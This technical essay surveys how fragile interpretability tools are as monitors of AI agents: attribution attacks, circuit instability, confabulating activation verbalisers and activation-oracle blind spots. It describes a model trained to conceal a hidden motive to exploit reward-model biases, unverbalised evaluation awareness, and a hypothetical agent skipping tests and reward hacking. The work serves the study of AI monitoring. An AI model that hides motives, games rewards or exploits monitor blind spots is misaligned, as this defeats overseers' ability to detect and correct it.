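Let $f(x)$ be the output that the engineers want to explain, such as the model's score for the action it chose, and let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be the numbers in its input. *Gradient attribution* gives each number the score

$$a_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes and everything else stays fixed. This describes the model at a single point. If the output has levelled off because the evidence is already overwhelming, the gradient can be close to zero even for the inputs that produced it. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

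$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar x + t(x - \bar x)\bigr)\, dt.$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$, so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

Gradients can be unstable because a small step $\delta$ affects the output and the gradient through different quantities:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta.$$

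Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. When a function has a small gradient but very large curvature, a step that barely affects the output can change the attribution completely.

The function $f = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100 x_2)$ has a gradient score of 1 for $x_1$ and $\cos(100 x_2)$ for $x_2$. At $x_2 = 0$, both scores are 1. Moving $x_2$ to $\pi/100$, or about 0.031, leaves the output unchanged because the sine is zero at both points, but the score of $x_2$ changes from $+1$ to $-1$. The second derivative with respect to $x_2$ averages about $-64$ over this move, which accounts for the change of $-2$, since $-64 \times 0.031 \approx -2$.

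With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of $0.01 \sin(100 x_2)$, which is zero at both points and never above 0.01. This is a better measure of how much $x_2$ contributed than the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny further change. Integrated gradients can still be unstable in more complicated functions, because the individual scores can change even when the output, and therefore their total, stays the same.

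### Attacks on image explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to photographs that would alter a network's attributions but not its predicted label. They took 512 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly and altered each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Over 300 small steps, they moved the attribution as far as they could from the original, keeping only pictures with the same predicted label. The altered pictures looked the same to people, but the attributions moved to parts of the picture that nobody would consider important. In one case, the attribution for "trailer truck" moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack also worked on integrated gradients, although that was the hardest method to mislead.

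Some of the instability occurred without an attacker. After random changes of the same size, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. This is less serious than it sounds, because random changes mostly left the overall shape of the explanation intact.

A search does better than chance because it can make many tiny changes work together. For a simple model $f = g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in every gradient score is

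$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If $w$ has length one and entries of equal size, changing each of $d$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, while random signs typically give about $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so searching for the worst direction makes $w \cdot \delta$ about 388 times as large as random signs typically do. In this simple model, the same change also has the largest effect on the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most changes the explanation differs from the one that most changes the prediction, so an attack can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

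Ghorbani and colleagues also raise a good objection to blaming the attribution method. The gradient is different at the altered picture, so the method reports it correctly, and the fragile part is the network. In the sine example, $-1$ is likewise the correct slope at $\pi/100$. The attribution describes the local gradient accurately, and the error comes when someone takes a high score to mean that the model relied on that input. To find out whether the agent would have run the test without the note from hour three, the engineers can delete the note and run that step again, which answers the question more directly than a slope does.

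An attacker can also choose what the false explanation shows. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the target explanation and $g$ is the network's output. They gave a picture of a dog the explanation that belonged to a picture of a cat. The attack worked on six attribution methods, with 100 images for each. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

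Their explanation is geometric. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. In the sine example, it turns by 90 degrees, from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

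Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature nearby, and $d_g$ is the distance between the two inputs along the surface. On a crumpled surface, that distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look identical may be far apart along it.

### Smoothing and robust training

The bound suggests reducing the curvature as a defence. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with a rounded version, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, when they computed the explanation. The curvature bound is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a more stable explanation. This restored the original explanations of the altered images, and attacks aimed at the smoothed method itself were less effective. *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient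 over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 copies.

In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 multiplies the score of $x_2$ by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. The score still changes sign, but it is now too small to make $x_2$ look important. However, a smoothed explanation describes a neighbourhood of the input, or a slightly different network, instead of the actual network at that input.

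*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares defences on ten classes of images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Sensitivity measures how far an attack can turn the attribution, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

| Defence | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
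| Training on adversarial inputs | 78% | 0.21 |
| Curvature penalty during training | 84% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation function before training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation function after training | 10% | 0.00 |

In the last row, smoothing made the explanations perfectly stable but left the network no more accurate than random guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided any loss of accuracy by using a smoothed copy of the network only for explanations, but engineers would still need to check that the copy makes the same predictions as the original.

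Training with the curvature penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, while raising the learning rate didn't slow training. Large learning steps tend to push training away from sharply curved solutions. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. But they trained small image models from scratch, and it's unclear how much a higher learning rate would help a large language model.

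The gains often disappeared for attributions based on attention weights. These weights sum to one, and a higher learning rate can concentrate them on a few tokens, which lets an attack change them more. The analysis also assumes the input has a fixed length, whereas an agent's context keeps growing.

### Attacks that change the network

All the attacks so far change the network's input and leave the network unchanged. An agent also changes its own input when it writes notes. Other attacks retrain the network so that its explanations mislead people. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains mathematically why this is possible. Suppose $x_2$ is zero in every real input. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 1000x_2$ then agree on all real data, but the gradient score of $x_2$ is 0 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Correct outputs on real data constrain the gradient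 only in the directions in which that data varies.

*Feature visualisation* searches for an artificial image that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible, to show what the feature detects. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, fine-tuned networks so that this search ended at a picture they chose. They altered the feature mainly on the artificial images the search passes through, and largely preserved its response to ordinary ones. In small networks, the search reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly. In ResNet-50, it produced a Dalmatian's eyes and fur but not the full composition. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a way to recover what the feature really detects.

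An agent can't change a feature visualisation by choosing its inputs, because the visualisation depends on the network's weights and the search, not on what the agent has written. These attacks are a reason to worry about who trained a model, but they are weak evidence about a model that steers its own context.

The argument about unconstrained gradients matters even when everyone is honest. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Real tokens occupy only isolated points in the space of possible embeddings, so a gradient with respect to an embedding partly describes how the model would respond to inputs that no text can produce.

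### From pixels to text

An agent can't adjust every token by a tiny amount, as an attack on an image adjusts pixels. It can only add, remove or replace tokens. That makes the image attacks hard to carry over, but it also means that even a small edit to a note is a large step, for which a bound based on tiny steps offers little protection. (A one-token edit can also change the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.)

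*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers must first decide which output to explain and what counts as an input. The output could be the score of one token, the probability of a whole reply or whether the answer is correct. The input could be divided into tokens, sentences or documents. Integrated gradients also takes a great deal of computation for the largest models, because it needs many passes through the network.

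The choice of unit matters especially when an agent repeats itself. Suppose the translation agent has copied its false note about the tests into three successive summaries, and any one copy is enough to make it skip the tests. An attribution method that removes one copy at a time gives each copy a score of zero, even though removing all three would change the decision. Because the repetition hides the cause, engineers would have to group the copies before computing the scores.

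### How much an attribution graph leaves out

*Attribution graphs* trace an output through a model's internal features as well as the words of its prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates the model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) with a small number of active features. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model or that it got wrong.

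To study one prompt, they freeze the attention weights and add back everything the transcoder got wrong, in the form of *error nodes*. The result matches the original model's output exactly. Each active feature $s$ then contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The exact match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes guarantee it.

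In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, the features and prompt words supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output traced all the way back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. Researchers then usually prune the graph to make it readable, which removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a further fifth of the explained behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

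Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graph's features affect one another as they do in the real model. They changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

Freezing attention leaves out another part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed features for option B leading to the answer "B". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. This gap is serious for long-running agents, whose most important step may be looking up one note among thousands.

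Unfamiliar text can produce a graph that explains almost nothing. In one test, the model refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. An agent whose notes have turned into private abbreviations might cause the same problem. Engineers can detect this failure by checking how much of the graph consists of error nodes. But a small share of error nodes doesn't prove that the explanation is good, because the transcoder may reproduce the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's.

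### Whether a circuit holds on other prompts

Recomputing an attribution at every step of a long run would take a lot of compute, so engineers might prefer to find the *circuit* behind a behaviour once and then monitor it. A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour largely on its own. This saves work only if the model uses the same circuit on later prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a task that required choosing a singular or plural verb. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. They compared circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within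 each group but had almost no overlap between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in another small model, Pythia-160M. In one case, they intervened on a circuit found for one prompt to encourage plural verbs on a different prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

They hoped that models trained to have few active connections might use one circuit for every template. Overlap between the circuits for different templates did increase in these sparse models. But overlap between the circuits for different tasks rose to a similar level, so the models may have been reusing the same components for unrelated purposes.

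Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found rewording less disruptive. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.799, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. Resampling the data without rewording it gave only 0.561, or about 72% shared. The results may be milder than Wu and colleagues' partly because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts before selecting a circuit, and because they didn't test paraphrases on the verb task, where the templates were so clearly separated.

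Their results also show that some of the variation comes from the tools. They measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, changing two of the method's settings produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was just 0.086. Engineers who find a different circuit at hour ten should therefore first check how much the circuit changes when they resample prompts from hour one.

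Wu and colleagues reduce this noise with a more careful version of integrated gradients. Suppose an internal activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps as the input moves from the baseline. It rises by 0.9 during the first step, when the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 during the second, when the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients weights the steps equally and gives a score of 0.5. Their method weights each gradient by how far the activation moved and gives 0.9, the activation's actual effect here. The circuits it found were at least as stable under resampling, and often more stable, but they still depended on the template.

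A poor score doesn't always mean that a circuit is wrong, either. A common measure of unfaithfulness is $|1 - Q_{\text{circuit}}/Q_{\text{model}}|$, where $Q$ is how much the behaviour changes between two contrasting prompts. If the change is 0.01 in the full model and 0.05 in the circuit, the score is 4, which looks very poor even though the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores in their data came from dividing by a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ in this way.

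Other studies find that part of a circuit survives rewording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded rating prompts for two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The circuits' components overlapped by more than 45% in every test, though the connections between them shifted. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of about 500 connections for paraphrases of one question and for the task as a whole, and found 66 connections shared by all of them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) also reports a stable core of features across prompts in its attribution graphs. Monitoring a shared core is more promising than monitoring a whole circuit, but a core that small may leave out whatever distinguishes an honest shortcut from a reward hack.

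*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit won't change when researchers make limited changes to the dataset they used to find it. It also cites work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to the input. A ten-hour context full of the agent's own summaries is a much larger change than either guarantee covers. Each time the agent rewords the task, it may switch to a different circuit without searching for one, and engineers who mapped only the original circuit would then be monitoring the wrong part of the model.

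## Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activations

People can read an attribution graph only because its features have names. If a name is wrong, an engineer can follow every connection correctly and still misunderstand the model. Any tool that turns activations into words carries this risk, and the risk is greater when the tool writes paragraphs, because a paragraph contains many more claims than a label.

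### Where feature labels come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, for example by keeping only the largest ones. Training rewards an accurate $\hat h$ and few active features.

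Neither equation contains labels for the features, so people or other models add them after training, based on the texts that activate each feature most. Researchers can check a label by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. The OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure warned that a label can pass the check by describing something that only tends to accompany what the feature does, and that such a label may fail when the data change. Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat this warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

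Bolukbasi and colleagues described such a failure in the language model BERT in 2021 and called it an *interpretability illusion*. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a simple theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. In 2024, Friedman and colleagues found a related illusion in simplified versions of a model's internal representations, which could match the original model on familiar data but not on new kinds of data. Similarly, a feature that engineers labelled "cheating" after reading texts about exams might respond to any mention of a test in coding notes.

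An SAE also encodes each token's activation separately, so shuffling the order of the activations would leave the training loss unchanged. Lubana and colleagues argued in 2025 that this amounts to assuming features at different moments are unrelated, although a model's activations change systematically as a text goes on. The activation at hour ten still contains information about earlier text, and an SAE can pick some of it up, but its training doesn't favour features that keep the same meaning from hour one to hour ten.

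### One changed word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a small edit can change the features an SAE finds. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest features for a text, they define the distance between two texts' features as

$$d_z(z, z') = 1 - \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}.$$

They then look for the worst case among texts $x'$ close to the original $x$:

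$$\max_{x'} \; d_z(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $d_x$ is the number of tokens someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In a second version, they look for an edit that makes the features resemble those of an unrelated text. They allowed only one replaced or added token in either case.

The tests covered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and came from four collections: harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and passages about art or science. For each combination of model, SAE and collection, the researchers chose 200 pairs of texts with few features in common. Changing one token could nearly double a text's overlap with the unrelated text in its pair, or cut its overlap with its own original features to between 20% and 30%. The researchers could also usually change a single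 targeted feature, and they could switch off about 90% of those they tried to switch off.

They consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active for the original text, probably because many of those never activate for any text.

Even when another language model replaced only one word with a synonym, the text kept just 66% to 73% of its features. However, none of these synonyms switched off any of the text's strongest features. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to disturb weaker features much more than the strongest ones.

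The model's own activations changed less than the SAE's output suggested. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for one broad concept in each collection, such as whether a request was harmful. After the adversarial edits, the share of texts in which the probe missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and often by less than one. The cut-off in $\phi$ may explain part of the difference. If an SAE sets every value below 1 to zero, a shift from 1.02 to 0.98 removes a feature from the list even though the activation has hardly changed.

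The case against SAEs also rests on an assumption about meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the difference in meaning between two texts, $d_c$, stays in proportion to the number of edits:

$$L_1\, d_x \le d_c \le L_2\, d_x$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. A relation of this kind is called *bi-Lipschitz*. Language often breaks it. Adding "not" to a note about what the user agreed to is a single edit that reverses the meaning, while a perfect synonym is a single edit that changes nothing, which the lower bound rules out. In a ten-token headline, one word can be most of the content, so the features sometimes ought to change. The probes show that the broad topic survived the edits, but they can't show that everything else did.

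### From an activation to a paragraph and back

The pair of models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train, a verbaliser and a reconstructor that has to recover the activation from the verbaliser's text, is called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Both start as copies of the model to be explained, and training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers record an activation $h$ at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers, and sample descriptions of it from the verbaliser.
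2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to that point, reads a description and outputs an estimate $\hat h$.
3. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce $\|h - \hat h\|^2$.
4. They adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions that led to better estimates become more likely.

By itself, the preliminary training on summaries recovers 30% to 40% of the variance. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

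The researchers also used the reconstructor to test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one test, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest more cautiously that the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts to it as it would to a sentence in its prompt. Under both interpretations, the activation influences the choice, but it might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief.

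### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation in order to rebuild it. Šekrst and Geld point out that information can identify something without describing it, as a passport number does for a person.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Let $V$ be the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one. For example, it could replace "the user agreed" with "the user refused" wherever it appears, and the reverse. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

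$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

The reconstructions and any score based on them are unchanged, but every description now states the opposite of the user's decision. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the descriptions are true when read literally.

Real NLAs start from readable summaries, so such a wholesale swap is unlikely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased Claude's descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the pair was not relying much on private meanings. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that small NLAs trained on template-based stories and marketplace scenes developed private meanings in all five standard runs. The reconstructor depended on false wording, and most of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto substituted a reconstructor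 that had never trained with that verbaliser. Denamganaï found signs of private meanings in a publicly released NLA for Gemma, but not in one for Qwen.

A more common problem seems to be that details hardly affect the score. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA's descriptions and changed them to false alternatives one at a time. This noticeably harmed the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed many topics that the activation was known to contain. Training the two models together may reduce the penalty for false details. If the verbaliser often names the wrong person, the reconstructor learns to ignore names, and a wrong name then barely affects the score. Some details may also be missing from the activation altogether, in which case no verbaliser could reliably report them. A probe was about a third as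 accurate on specific facts as on the general topic.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started one natural language autoencoder (NLA) from deliberately implausible descriptions. Denamganaï reports that this NLA recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Zhang and Turner avoid calling the implausible claims false, because an odd description could still be true of the model's computation.

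### How much of the text is invented

Researchers call it *confabulation* when a verbaliser states invented details as fact. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the descriptions from four released NLAs into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Even so, a language model that saw only a description picked the passage's true continuation out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

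The judge had only the text up to the token in question, so it could mark a statement about what the model was going to write next as unsupported even when the statement was correct. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a verbaliser is wrong about a model's plans.

Lek and colleagues also repeated the training on three open models. Unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whatever the cause, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction produces confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude NLAs. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Longer training didn't make the descriptions more truthful in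 either study.

### Telling a true account from a false one

A monitor can tolerate some invented details if the description still helps it choose between a true account and a false one. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real user conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. Monitors given different kinds of evidence then ranked the accounts. A gain of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from a different conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

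Monitors that used the NLA were good at identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen, but much worse at separating the true account from rival accounts. A language model given the NLA's description gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model gained 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answer did little better than the NLA's description, with a gain of 19%.

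The conversation's advantage in this test was predictable, because Denamganaï proves that when a conversation settles whether an account is true, a description of the activation can't contain more information about that question than the conversation does. A tool that reads activations is more useful for questions that the text doesn't settle. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether monitors could tell that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can be established by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information. Similarly, the text doesn't settle whether the translation agent skipped a test because of its own false note.

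Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied causes on a larger scale. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameter names were misleading. Thousands of these investigations produced a set of edits with measured effects. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

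None of the tools improved the predictor's accuracy overall. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and several attempts to use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never described one as causing the other. The tools sometimes helped, as with the misleading parameter names, and sometimes misled the predictor, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

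Karvonen and colleagues give reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Anthropic's audits often use these tools to find out what a model believed, which editing a prompt cannot directly settle. But findings about beliefs often imply causal claims. An engineer who reads that an agent considered a shortcut legitimate will probably conclude that it would not have taken a shortcut it considered illegitimate. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive.

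### Blind spots in activation oracles

Engineers might retrain a tool on an agent's activations if they worry that its training didn't cover the agent's usual inputs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows how this can go wrong. The study trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. It then trained activation oracles on these copies and asked them to name the secret word.

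An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret, and only 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. An oracle's blind spot depended on which copy it was trained on. When the model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the opposite.

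A linear probe could still find the information inside the oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers raised the probability of the right word, so the fault lay mainly in how the oracle turned that information into an answer. The study doesn't establish why the blind spot forms. The oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in every training example because it never helps distinguish one answer from another.

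If that is right, retraining an oracle on the translation agent's long runs could teach it to overlook whatever is always present in them, including a lasting false belief. The evidence comes from one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret.

### Successful audits

NLAs have done well when investigators used them to form ideas, then checked those ideas in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented study, which listed 52 biases that AI systems that grade responses supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this.

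An investigating agent had to find the root cause, and with an NLA it could do so without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. The agent would typically get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, run the NLA on the response, and find descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA's own training text did not include the invented study, so its descriptions contained information that was not in that text. But the researchers had built the NLA from a copy of the same model, whose weights already contained that knowledge. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models, and SAEs did not reliably help.

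They also used an NLA to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to these changes in the same way. The results show that the NLA detects something related to testing, even if "belief" is too strong a word for it.

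### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the standard reward treats incomplete information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and has length one. A description that correctly says "east or west" rules out half of the options. But the average of east and west is zero. If $\mu$ is the average of the remaining options, the smallest possible expected error for a guess of length one is

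$$2 - 2\|\mu\| = 2,$$

exactly what it would be with no description. The verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough to identify the activation as east. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text did not support, and a score out of 100 for predicting from the description whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

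| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Prediction, standard | Prediction, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

This is a real improvement at little cost, but most of the claims remain unsupported.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reward a verbaliser directly for accuracy. It tries to recover the source text from an activation, and training favours attempts that preserve the text's gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. On Llama-3.1-8B, these answers scored 0.61 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The method also invented patient names much less often on clinical summaries, a kind of text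 it had not trained on. After four rounds of training, however, 28% of its outputs were highly repetitive. The texts had at most 64 tokens. The training also rewards recovery of text that engineers already have in an agent's log, so it gives no direct reason to expect accuracy about a model's plans.

Dingeto would change the model being explained. His method, *RECAP*, adds small linear predictors during the model's training, so that it minimises

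$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}.$$

The second term is small only if a linear predictor can read chosen facts from the activations. In the template-based tests, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, 44% of the words a verbaliser reported were in the text with RECAP, compared with 6% without it. A fresh probe was more reliable than the verbaliser, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The probe's AUC was still 0.95 when Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high.

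For 64 chosen words, the harm to the model's language ability was too small to distinguish from zero. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, and the benefit does not extend to other facts. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. Even a fact that is easy to read from the activations may not influence what the model does.

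### Descriptions of a ten-hour run

Some of these studies tested inputs unlike the tools' training data: Li and colleagues used edited texts, Zhao and colleagues used clinical summaries, and another study audited the model with a hidden motive. Others tested text the model had written, including the hints about secret words, the responses in CHIVE and Claude's answers during evaluations. Lek and colleagues' work on confabulation and Dingeto's audit used mostly ordinary web text, standard datasets or templates. None of the studies tested a tool during a long run in which an agent kept rereading its own notes, so nobody knows whether descriptions can reverse during a conversation as some probe readings do.

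The closest evidence comes from 50 Claude Code transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used as a comparison for their evaluation tests. The NLA flagged two of them, and both were about designing evaluations. That is a low false-alarm rate for one concept in real agent work, but it doesn't show what the NLA would miss.

Results may be worse on an agent's notes, because about 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. None of the text came from the model that the NLA was meant to explain.

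The compute required is a further obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, so engineers have to choose where to look. Suppose the evidence of a reward hack is visible at 100 tokens. Fifty random samples from a response of 5,000 tokens would have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of including at least one of them. With fifty samples from a run of 500,000 tokens, the chance would be about 1%. Engineers would need a signal that takes less compute, such as a probe, to choose where to run the verbaliser, and if the probe misses the hack, they will never read a description of it.

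## Whether models can steer their internal readings on purpose

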